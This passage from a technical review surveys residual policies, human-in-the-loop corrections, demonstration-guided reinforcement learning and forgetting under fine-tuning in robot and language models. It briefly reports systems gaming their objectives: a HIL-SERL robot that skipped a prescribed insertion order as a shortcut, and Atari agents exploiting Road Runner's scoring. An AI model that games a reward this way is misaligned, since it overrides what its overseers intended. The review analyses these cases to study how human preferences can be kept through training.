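The difference may come from the amount of data, since Res-HIL's operator kept supplying corrections throughout training. Whatever its cause, the difference greatly affects what the robot learns from people. Singh and colleagues compared the reward-trained residual with one that imitated the person within the same limits. Where the corrections were large enough to matter, the two agreed on the direction of the main movement only 38% of the time. If people slowed an arm near people's hands but the reward depended only on how many cups it delivered, the reward-trained residual could learn from them where to intervene and then speed the arm up there.

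### When retraining the whole policy works better

Engineers could instead use the corrections to update the base policy. In TRANSIC, fine-tuning on the corrections by imitation reduced success at grasping from 60% to 35%. With IWR, a method that gives extra weight to human interventions, grasping succeeded 60% of the time with a quarter of the corrections but only 40% with all of them. The gated residual improved from 65% to 95% over the same range. Jiang and colleagues conclude that updating the base policy in these ways tends to erase the original policy.

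Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with fine-tuning, which made both robots perform worse than before. Retraining from scratch on the original demonstrations and the corrections together was stable but changed little. They think the original data outweighed the corrections because there was much more of it, just as a long first stage outweighs later experience for the learner that counts its experiences.

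Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, found the opposite. They compared several ways of learning from corrections in two simulated tasks, putting strawberries in a bowl and opening a fridge before picking up a radio. A person decided when to interrupt the robot, and a program then generated the corrective movements. After 100 correction episodes in four rounds, retraining raised success to 93% on the strawberry task and 90% on the fridge task. A residual on the frozen base policy ended at 47% and 20%, below the 53% and 40% that the base policy scored alone. The strawberry drop is within the variation between test runs, but every run of the fridge task with the residual scored below every run without it.

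| Study | Base policy learned from | Corrections | Base alone | Frozen base plus residual | Whole policy updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (*TRANSIC*) | RL in simulation | 1,043 over four tasks | 36% | 81% | 23% to 46%, depending on method |
| Xu and colleagues, books | 150 demonstrations | 50 episodes | 40% | 100% | About 10% fine-tuned, 38% retrained |
| Xu and colleagues, belt | 150 demonstrations | 50 episodes | 20% | 70% | About 5% fine-tuned, 25% retrained |
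| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 20 demonstrations | 20 to 45 minutes of supervised practice | 45% | 97% | 56% |
| Singh and colleagues | About 55 demonstrations | 8 to 10 attempts per task | 33% | 75% | Not tested |
| Ai and colleagues, strawberries | 75 scripted demonstrations | 100 episodes | 53% | 47% | 93% |
| Ai and colleagues, fridge and radio | 100 scripted demonstrations | 100 episodes | 40% | 20% | 90% |

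Much of the disagreement probably comes from what "updating the whole policy" involves. The successful method in I3L and one of the weak ones in TRANSIC are both called HG-DAgger, but they trained on different data. The TRANSIC version, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, trained only on human interventions. In I3L, Ai and colleagues also trained on the original demonstrations and started each round from the same initial weights, which amounts to full replay.

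Retraining helped much more in I3L than in Compliant Residual DAgger. Both included the original data in retraining, so replay doesn't explain the difference. The proportion of corrections can't fully explain it either, because after the first round of I3L's strawberry task, success had already risen from 53% to 76% with 25 correction episodes and 75 demonstrations, the same ratio as in Compliant Residual DAgger. The tasks also differed, and flipping books depends heavily on forces that a retrained base policy could not sense.

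I3L's residual was also unusually hard to learn. It had no gate and could cover the full range of actions, so nothing in the design kept it small. It also produced 8 or 15 steps at a time, whereas the residual in Compliant Residual DAgger produced only a tenth of a second of movement. Ai and colleagues suggest that some corrections required residuals too large to learn easily. If so, letting people overrule a base policy involves a tradeoff, because large reversals require a residual with a large range, which may make it unreliable.

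Ai and colleagues then used retraining on six tasks with real robots, including packing books and preparing breakfast. Across all eight tasks, average success rose from 26% to 94%. Adding the same number of ordinary demonstrations raised it to only 58%. So correcting the policy where it failed helped much more than adding ordinary demonstrations, even when the base policy wasn't frozen.

### Where nobody corrected

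People tend to intervene at a few critical moments, so most situations come without a correction. Xu and colleagues warn that a residual trained only on corrections can behave badly around those situations, because it has no examples of leaving the base policy alone. They tried two remedies. For the book task, they also trained on the uncorrected steps, with a target correction of zero. For the belt task, they had the person hold the handle throughout 15 of the 50 episodes and treated every step as a correction, even when the person barely pushed. They found the zero targets more useful when the base policy was already fairly reliable.

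Setting the target to zero counts the person's inaction as approval. This is often reasonable for book flipping, because a person watching closely will notice a failure. It is riskier for a preference about how the robot behaves, because someone who didn't see the arm pass close to an oven glove, or didn't reach the controls in time, would teach the robot to keep its old speed there.

In I3L, Ai and colleagues retrained a policy on everything the robot had done, including the uncorrected parts of its attempts. Success fell to 11% in the strawberry task but reached 88% in the fridge task, so the risk of retraining this way depends on how good the uncorrected behaviour was.

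A gate has to recognize when a correction is due. Singh and colleagues first trained one on the moments when a person was correcting the robot. It never opened in ten new attempts without a person, probably because the person's intervention had already changed what the robot observed. A gate trained on the five steps before each correction opened in all ten. But for the marker task, it identified only 17 of 36 corrections in attempts held back from training. When the gate misses a correction, the robot follows the base policy and so acts as it first learned to.

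The evidence on new objects is more encouraging. Jiang and colleagues took the grasping and screwing skills corrected on table legs and tested them on a lamp, without further training. The arm succeeded 75% of the time, while a policy updated with IWR succeeded about a third of the time. The corrected skills carried over fairly well, but the test didn't cover preferences. The same people would presumably have corrected a light bulb and a table leg in similar ways, whereas a preference about hands and gloves could depend on distinctions that matter much less for grasping.

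### Human teaching as the frozen stage

All of these studies measure whether the robot completes its task. The base policy and the corrections serve the same goal, so a higher success rate doesn't show which would prevail if people wanted the task done differently. Even in TRANSIC, where the robot first learns in simulation, people mostly correct errors of physics and perception. To test a real conflict, a study would need a base policy trained for speed, people who correct it towards gentleness, and separate measurements of speed and gentleness.

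One Res-HIL task comes closer, and its frozen policy is the one that learned from people. The robot had to fit a lid into an opening by inserting one edge first and then the other, because forcing it straight through could damage the parts. Iavorskaia and colleagues compared their method with HIL-SERL, which uses demonstrations and interventions to train the whole policy by RL. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time but skipped the prescribed order in 16% of trials, while the residual version followed the order in every trial. HIL-SERL was also much faster, averaging 2.0 seconds per success against 6.0. Training the whole policy by RL seems to have led to a shortcut that was less likely with the frozen policy learned from demonstrations. But this is only one task, and the base policy alone succeeded just 44% of the time, so the later corrections must have contributed too.

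In *Residual Compliant Policy*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately reversed the usual order by having the robot learn from people first and simulation second. An operator guided an arm through three tasks that involved tipping over boxes and cubes, giving seven demonstrations in all. The operator also used a button to choose when the arm should be stiff and when it should yield to contact. The researchers expanded the demonstrations in simulation, trained a base policy on them and froze it, then used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a residual correction. In 40 hard tests, with shoves, heavier objects and unfamiliar starting positions, the base policy succeeded 35 times and the corrected policy succeeded all 40 times.

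The residual could change only the arm's target position. The base policy kept control of the arm's orientation and stiffness, so training in simulation could not overwrite the operator's choice of when the arm should yield. The residual could still make the arm press harder, however. When the arm presses steadily on an object, the force is its stiffness multiplied by the distance between its actual and target positions, so a residual that doubles this distance doubles the force at the same stiffness. In the tests, peak forces stayed about the same or fell, from 10.0 to 8.5 newtons when flipping a cube, and the arm finished 7% to 18% faster. But the engineers had also included a penalty for excessive force in the simulation's reward, which probably helped keep the arm gentle.

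## Reinforcement learning that starts from or mixes in human demonstrations

Freezing a policy protects what it has learned, but many researchers who combine demonstrations with a reward train one network on both. They usually use the human data before or alongside the reward, whereas the robot arm learned from a reward first and from people later. Three methods from 2017 established this approach. Although dated, their formulas show how differently engineers can treat the same demonstrations once training with the reward begins.

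### Three formulas from 2017

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained agents on 42 Atari games. Their method, DQfD, estimates a Q-value for each action and normally takes the action with the highest. It trains first on recordings of a person playing and then on its own play as well. For the recordings, it adds a *margin loss*:

loss = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E),

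where s is the situation, a_E is the person's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss reaches zero only when the person's action rates at least 0.8 above every alternative. If the network rates a fast pass at 5 and the demonstrated slow pass at 4.5, the loss is 5.8 − 4.5 = 1.3.

The reward can still outweigh the person's choice, because another loss penalizes the squared error in the Q-values. Suppose the two losses have equal weight and both actions come up equally often. The margin loss then lowers the fast pass's Q-value by 0.5 and raises the slow pass's by 0.5, so the agent chooses the slow pass only if the reward favours the fast one by less than 1. Hester and colleagues never delete the recordings from the training data, so the margin loss continues to favour the person's choice throughout training.

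In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues made the pull fade. They taught a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, hammer a nail, open a door and turn a pen, using 25 demonstrations per task. (The pen demonstrations came from another trained policy, because people found the task hard in virtual reality without a sense of touch.) Their method, DAPG, begins with imitation. Each later update then makes well-rewarded actions more likely and also makes the demonstrated actions more likely, the latter with weight

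w = 0.1 · 0.95^k · A_max,

where k counts the updates and A_max is the largest advantage in the latest batch, meaning how far an action beat the policy's average. If A_max stays constant, the weight halves about every 13.5 updates. After 100 updates it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its starting value. The hand reached 90% success after 30 to 55 updates, depending on the task, when the weight was between 21% and 6% of its start. Rajeswaran and colleagues reason that the demonstrations are at least as good as the policy's own actions early on, but would bias the policy once it performs comparably.

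Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, replaced the timetable with a test. Their *Q-filter* applies imitation only where the demonstrated action has a higher Q-value than the policy's own:

loss = Σ ‖π(s) − a_E‖² · 1[ Q(s, a_E) > Q(s, π(s)) ],

where π(s) is the policy's action and the last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With demonstrations from virtual reality, a simulated arm learned to stack three blocks 99% of the time. Imitation alone managed 1%.

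Imitation followed by ordinary RL also reached only 1%. The critic, the network that estimates Q-values, was untrained when RL began, and Nair and colleagues report that the imitated policy's weights were "destroyed in the very first epoch". The untrained critic made the policy lose what it had learned from people before any real disagreement between the demonstrations and the reward could matter. The Q-filter also depends on a good critic. In the experiments of *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), it did worse than a smoothly decreasing weight, possibly because the critic's early mistakes weakened the guidance.

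### Demonstrations that the reward is meant to outgrow

All three methods use human demonstrations mainly to help the system find the reward. When Rajeswaran and colleagues rewarded the hand only for finishing a task, it never succeeded by random exploration on three of the four tasks. With demonstrations, it learned the ball task in the equivalent of about 6 hours of robot time, but it needed 98 hours without them, even with a reward the researchers had carefully designed to guide it. Engineers count it as a success when the policy no longer needs the demonstrations. DQfD, for example, beat the best human demonstration in 14 of the 42 games.

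The same design is a poor way to teach a preference that the reward leaves out. The robot arm's scoring rule scores a careful pass about 50 points below a quick one, so an accurate critic would rate the demonstrated careful pass below the arm's own fast one, and the Q-filter would drop the examples that teach gentleness. DAPG would phase them out on a schedule. DQfD would keep them, but at the weights in the example above, its margin loss could not close the 50-point gap.

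Something similar may have happened in the Atari game Road Runner, where agents usually exploit the scoring by playing very differently from humans. The best human demonstration scored 20,200. DQfD beat that score and eventually matched an agent that had seen no demonstrations. Hester and colleagues don't say whether DQfD used the exploit, but matching that agent's score suggests it did.

Human habits can last longer when the reward doesn't favor one behavior over another. Rajeswaran and colleagues observed that the hand still moved in a human-like way after RL, while hands trained without demonstrations gripped objects awkwardly. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also describes DAPG as outperforming the demonstrations while keeping their style. This fits the KL formula, in which two actions with equal reward keep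 the same relative odds. But the researchers judged the style by watching the hand move, and the weight on the demonstrations hadn't fully faded when training succeeded.

People's preferences can also shape the reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) uses DQfD to train an agent on a reward learned this way. The demonstrations help the agent get started, and the learned reward can still reinforce what people prefer after the demonstrations have lost their influence.

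### When fine-tuning destroys skills it will need

Reinforcement learning sometimes weakens a skill the model learned earlier, even when keeping that skill would earn more reward. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into situations close to its start and situations far from it. A pretrained policy may handle the far situations well, but it hardly ever reaches them early in fine-tuning. Because the policy uses the same weights in both kinds of situation, training on the close ones damages its skill in the far ones.

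In the paper's simplest example, an agent on a line must walk right to an apple and then left back home, and it has already learned the walk home. Its policy has only two adjustable numbers, a weight on an input that shows which half of the task it is in and a bias that affects both halves equally. If "go left" is stored mostly in the bias, learning to go right erases the way home. If it is stored in the weight, learning one half interferes much less with the other. Forgetting gets worse as the apple moves further away, because the agent takes longer to reach the walk home and practise it again.

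Wołczyk and colleagues then ran tests in three larger environments. In each, the policy learned the old skill before RL on the full task began. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game, it had learned only from the seventh room onwards. In a simulated robot task with four steps, it had learned the last two. In NetHack, a dungeon game, it had learned the whole game by imitating a bot called AutoAscend, but so imperfectly that it rarely left the first level.

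They compared several ways to retain the old skill. *Elastic weight consolidation* penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to the old policy. *Behavioural cloning* keeps training the network to match the old policy in stored situations, which is a form of replay. *Kickstarting* also trains the network to stay close to the old policy, but in the situations that the new policy visits.

| Training in NetHack | Average score |
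|---|---|
| Imitation policy before RL | 5,218 |
| RL from scratch | 776 |
| RL fine-tuning, no retention | 647 |
| RL fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| RL fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| RL fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning left the agent with about an eighth of its original score. In the robot task, plain fine-tuning did almost no better than training from scratch, while fine-tuning with behavioural cloning completed all four steps 80% of the time. Kickstarting failed completely in the robot task and in Montezuma's Revenge because it kept the network close to the old policy even in the early steps, which that policy had never learned.

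NetHack's Sokoban levels resemble a preference that the immediate reward ignores, because solving these box-pushing puzzles earns nothing at first but unlocks valuable equipment. With plain fine-tuning, the agent lost the ability to solve them. With kickstarting, it also had trouble keeping that ability because it rarely reached those levels, whereas behavioural cloning on the expert's games kept training it on the puzzles. To preserve gentleness through further training, the arm's engineers would likewise need to replay scenes with hands, because staying close to the old policy in scenes without people may not be enough.

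OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) is an earlier case of a model learning from people first. The researchers trained a network to imitate Minecraft players in about 70,000 hours of online video, then to imitate play from the start of the game. Finally, they used RL to reward it for each item needed to make a diamond pickaxe, with a penalty of 0.2 times the KL divergence from the imitation policy. The agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes and a diamond one in 2.5%.

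Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only early items such as logs and crafting tables. The researchers think it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while practising how to chop wood. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since they also lowered the learning rate in the run without the penalty. They did so because the agent didn't even learn to collect logs at the standard rate.

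The researchers multiplied the penalty by 0.9995 after every iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations. A weak penalty failed to protect the old skills, and a strong one kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly. Gradually reducing the penalty protects the skills early on and eventually lets the agent pursue the reward, however far that takes it from human play. This makes sense for a task like making pickaxes, but if the imitation policy also had a preference that conflicted with the reward, the same schedule would remove the protection for that preference.

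### People who step in during training

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of training to real robots in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The paper introduced HIL-SERL, the method used to train the robot that sometimes skipped the prescribed order in the lid-fitting task. Most of their robots started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practised while a person took over whenever they got stuck. Half of each training batch came from a store of demonstrations and interventions, and half from data gathered during practice, so human data and reward shaped the policy at the same time. The person's actions served as examples of what leads to success, but no term in the objective trained the robot to copy them.

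The robots succeeded in every test, on tasks such as inserting computer memory and assembling furniture. Policies trained by imitation, with at least comparable human data, had an average success rate of 49.7%. People had to intervene less and less, and eventually not at all. The interventions contributed to the robots' success, since a version without them averaged 49% on three of the tasks despite having ten times as many demonstrations. DAPG, which holds the policy closer to the demonstrations, averaged 33%.

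HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. They were rewarded only for success, but RL normally counts a reward slightly less the later it arrives, which favours quick solutions. The extra speed was welcome in these tasks, but in the arm's kitchen the same discounting could gradually train out a slow pass that people had demonstrated, even if the engineers had removed the penalty for each step.

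Some newer systems make it clearer that the person's role is to help with exploration. *UniIntervene* (2026) replaces the person with a learned critic that triggers interventions and supplies the recovery movement. That makes sense if interventions are meant to get the task moving again, but such a critic would not intervene just because someone dislikes how the robot is doing a task that is going well. *ROVE* (2026) starts from the observation that people steering humanoid robots are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and uses a learned value function to extract a better policy from their interventions. Like the related Q-filter, it may treat deliberate caution as hesitation if the value function measures only progress on the task.

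Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, give human corrections a more lasting role. They start with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They fine-tune it on demonstrations, freeze it, and train a residual policy by RL while people make corrections. A separate network predicts how a person would correct each action and how much such corrections vary. RL then has to keep the following quantity below a fixed limit:

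(1/D) · Σ (action − predicted human action)² / variance of the corrections,

where the sum runs over the D components of the action. Suppose people always slow the arm to nearly the same speed near a hand, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but steer it sideways by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A departure of 0.2 then adds (0.2/0.1)², or 4, to the sum if it is in speed, and only 0.16 if it is sideways. The reward can reshape the path much more easily than the speed.

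Across three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time. With the same amount of practice, RLT, a method that uses corrections without measuring their consistency, reached 57.5%. The frozen model alone reached 38.8%. These figures measure skill, so they don't establish that BEE would preserve a human preference when the reward favors something else. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of what people want. Operators might all move slowly because the controls are awkward, and a preference that only some of them held would look like noise.

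### What robot models forget when they learn from people

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn from human demonstrations after pretraining on web data, and this later stage can damage what they learned in the first. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after the vision-language model Qwen3-VL was fine-tuned on robot data alone, its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of general visual questions didn't prevent the decline.

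POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score far higher than this. The model may have stopped producing usable answers rather than lost its ability to interpret images. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) supports this distinction. It found that such models retained knowledge of earlier robot tasks even when their performance on those tasks dropped.

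But other studies have found damage to perception itself. *MAPS* (2025) reviews work in which fine-tuning on robot actions degraded a model's sense of depth, drew its attention to irrelevant parts of unfamiliar scenes, and made it oversensitive to backgrounds and to the wording of instructions. This matters for the coverage test because demonstrations could teach an arm to slow down near bare hands while weakening the general visual knowledge it needs to recognize a hand in an oven glove. The arm would then fail in the new kitchen because training on human demonstrations had overwritten too much of what it learned first.

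Results on replay differ between studies that measured different things. *TwinBrainVLA* tested whether a model could still answer questions about pictures after learning to move a robot, and found that an equal mix of old and new data did not preserve that ability. The study of pretrained models' resistance to forgetting tested whether a robot model could still perform earlier robot tasks after learning new ones, and found that replaying about 2% of the training data was highly effective. Even where mixing helps, engineers need many training runs and real-world tests to find a ratio that preserves general knowledge without harming control, according to *Actions as Language* (2025).

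How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models on one task after another with RL and found little forgetting. The forgetting came back when supervised fine-tuning replaced RL. The paper's explanation is that supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every action in the data, including those the model previously gave a low probability, while RL reinforces actions that the model itself tries, so its updates tend to stay closer to existing behaviour.

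This seems to conflict with the findings of Wołczyk and colleagues, whose agents forgot badly under RL. But their networks were much smaller, with 33 million weights in the NetHack policy, and they didn't study models with over a billion. *Simple Recipe Works* attributes the resistance partly to large-scale pretraining, and the study of pretrained models' resistance found that such models forget much less than small policies trained from scratch. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, also substantially reduces forgetting.

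When used to teach values, supervised fine-tuning can introduce new behaviour but risks erasing other things the arm had learned. RL preserves more of the existing behaviour, including the unwanted habit of rushing past hands.

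## What fine-tuning makes language models forget

The trade-off between learning something new and keeping what was learned before also affects language models, and researchers have measured it more closely in them than in robots. Most of these measurements concern abilities, such as recalling facts or following a format. A model can stop showing an ability in its answers while its network still holds nearly everything the ability requires, so a drop in test scores doesn't necessarily mean the ability is gone.

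### Counting what a model forgets

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in early neural networks that learned one thing after another. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first remedies tried to stop a network's weights from changing drastically. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced one of these, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. It preserved much of the NetHack agent's old skill. Large language models seldom lose everything they learned in pretraining, but post-training often makes them worse at some tasks, an effect known as the alignment tax.

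Researchers usually measure two things: the *gain*, which is the rise in accuracy on the task the model trains on, and the *drop*, which is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks. An average can hide forgetting, because a newly learned fact cancels out a forgotten one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks each question separately and counts the answers that change from right to wrong.

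Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. It gets 800 right before fine-tuning and 700 afterwards, because 150 right answers became wrong and 50 wrong ones became right. Accuracy fell by 10 points, but the model lost 15% of the answers. Some of those were lucky guesses, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the share they would expect to lose by chance:

chance losses = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after),

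where a is accuracy and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates lucky guesses. If the model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know, 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones. With 30% of answers wrong afterwards, about 20 of the losses are chance, which leaves 13% as forgetting. The correction is probably too small. If the model was guessing at the same questions both times, it would get three-quarters of its lucky answers wrong the second time, about 50 rather than 20.

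### Released models and narrow experiments

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training, on 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into one that follows requests, caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, and improved performance in mathematics. Training base models to reason at length caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Larger models generally forgot less.

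In some of the worst cases, models failed to answer in the required form. A model specialised for code might answer a question about a US president and then continue by writing code. Another model answered with a number when the test required the letter of an option. The tests counted such answers as lost knowledge, although the model may have retained the fact.

Experiments with narrow training show much more damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning on nutrition, one model's rate of acknowledging that a query wasn't about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. The breadth of the data probably explains much of the difference. Harmon and colleagues also found consistently high forgetting in models trained narrowly on code reasoning,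 and less in models trained on a broader mixture.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less

Chen and colleagues compared SFT with RL by training four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on one task at a time: following precise instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. For SFT, the models imitated correct answers from a much larger Llama model. For RL, they wrote their own answers and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the results for the two larger models, in percentage points. The drop in performance is measured on the tasks a model had not trained on, harder mathematics and two safety tests. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

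| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

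A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, reduced forgetting under SFT, but the models were less accurate on the new task. The drop averages abilities together with safety behaviour, so we can't tell from these figures whether a model lost knowledge, safety behaviour or some of both.

Harmon and colleagues found SFT and RL similar enough in released models to analyse them together. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the models differed in their data and starting points as well as their training method. But one of their clearest cases of forgetting was a mathematics model that had gone through RL, so RL does not always prevent forgetting.

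### Two explanations for the difference

Chen and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to *on-policy* data, the responses a model produces during training. They ruled out two other explanations. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, also forgot little. REINFORCE raised Qwen's arithmetic accuracy by 11.9 points with no drop on other tasks, whereas SFT raised it by 10.4 points and lowered performance on other tasks by 29.2. So RL's low forgetting can't just result from learning less.

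Models forget less when their training data comes from a recent version of themselves. A model still forgot badly when the researchers collected its correct answers once, before training, and used them for SFT. When they collected fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the new task matched or beat ordinary SFT.

Their explanation starts from the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimizes. If π* is the ideal policy and π the model, SFT minimizes KL(π*‖π), and RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π‖π*). SFT may therefore take probability from old abilities to cover every response in the examples, whereas RL can move one cluster of responses and leave others alone. This fits the explanation in *Simple Recipe Works* for robot models. In a simulation with one old cluster and one new one, SFT reduced the overlap with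 the old cluster by 0.12, while RL left it largely intact. With a single cluster, RL reduced the overlap more than SFT did, by 0.70 compared with 0.64. RL's advantage therefore depends on old and new behaviour being fairly separate in the model, which Chen and colleagues think is the realistic case.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) emphasize how far training moves the model. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used dozens of settings for each method, without any KL penalty. RL again kept more of the old abilities at the same level of new skill.

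To find out why, they built a small task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Suppose the original network gives probability 0.4 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.4 to odd digits. The always-correct policy closest to the original keeps the proportions among the correct answers, giving two-thirds to "4" and one-third to "8". Its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Training examples always labeled "8" are just as correct, but a policy that copies them has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

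The same network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, so the researchers could use that skill to measure forgetting. The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71% for the language models. Changes in the network's weights accounted for at most 58% in the digit task. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the set of correct labels closest to the original network's own answers, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on which answers a model learns to give than on the algorithm used to train it.

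Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, RL converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among those that always earn the reward, where π₀ is the original policy. In their experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π), although KL(π‖π₀) predicted it nearly as well. The theorem therefore matches the measured relationship only loosely. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship did not always hold in their own experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the mechanism by which a larger shift on one task damages performance on another.

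Both explanations concern the side effects of training. They give reason to expect that RL on arithmetic will leave a model's knowledge of history intact, but not that RL will preserve a behaviour its reward penalizes.

### How correct demonstrations cause errors

SFT can damage old abilities even when every example is right. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, analyse a simple case in which several replies have the same meaning. For instance, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher may favour one of them. Their model chooses the reply with the highest score, which has two parts:

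score of a reply = score of its meaning + score of its style.

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards only the meaning, so a model that starts without style preferences never acquires any. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also teaches the teacher's preferred wording, and this preference spreads to other prompts because the model computes both scores from the same features.

Suppose the teacher always phrases "yes" the same way but varies how it phrases "no". On an old question whose answer is no, the meaning scores might be 1.2 for "no" and 1.0 for "yes". If training on a new task has added 0.5 to the teacher's phrasing of "yes", that reply now scores 1.5, and the model answers wrongly because it learned the phrasing.

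Liang and colleagues prove that this must happen when the average of the new task's prompts is not zero and the teacher's preference for particular wordings is stronger for one answer than for the other. SFT then causes errors on both the old and the new task for an initial period of training, while RL causes none. The proof covers a model with two possible meanings, fixed features and exactly computed updates. Real models begin with many preferences about wording, so RL is unlikely to avoid errors entirely in practice.

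### What replay costs

Replay offers a more direct way to keep old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models*, which introduced the four-task experiment with self-generated examples, also tested replay on ordinary text. The researchers trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. They added a second term to the training objective:

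total loss = loss on new text + λ · loss on replayed text.

The version that forgot least used the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models as the replay loss. Text written by the original model worked as well as real pretraining text, so a developer doesn't need the original corpus. By default, each step used a quarter as much replayed text as new text. The developer also has to generate the replayed text and run the original model on it to get its predictions.

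Replay can save at least as much work as it adds. It let the researchers use a high learning rate and finish much sooner without much forgetting. A low learning rate also reduces forgetting without replay, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to learn the new material.

Replay works only if the model has spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, a model of the same size could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. This may matter for small commercial models, since developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

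In the largest test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, to write a hardware description language. They generated replay text by giving the model only the marker that opens a document and letting it continue. The resulting passages resembled pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper or a piece of Python code. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL penalty, but training the model to predict that text caused more forgetting than using no replay.

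A replay set of encyclopedia-like text protects what the model knows about the world. It may do little to preserve how the model treats users, which the three tests did not measure. A preference learned from people would presumably need its own replay data, like the arm's scenes with hands.

### Erased or suppressed

A model that stops doing something may have lost the ability or just stopped using it. In 2024 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning often changes a model's implicit inference about which task it faces. Chen and colleagues describe this as the model picking the wrong one from a mixture of things it could do, so a carefully chosen prompt can bring the old ability back.

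Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined the internal workings of small networks. In one experiment, they took a network that could count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the training strings, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could count the old letter and add a constant. Across their experiments, the networks usually learned a thin "wrapper" like this around an existing ability. Removing a few weights or neurons brought the original behaviour back, as did a few steps of training on the original task. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* supports a similar view of larger models, which became better at keeping track of entities in a text after fine-tuning on mathematics.

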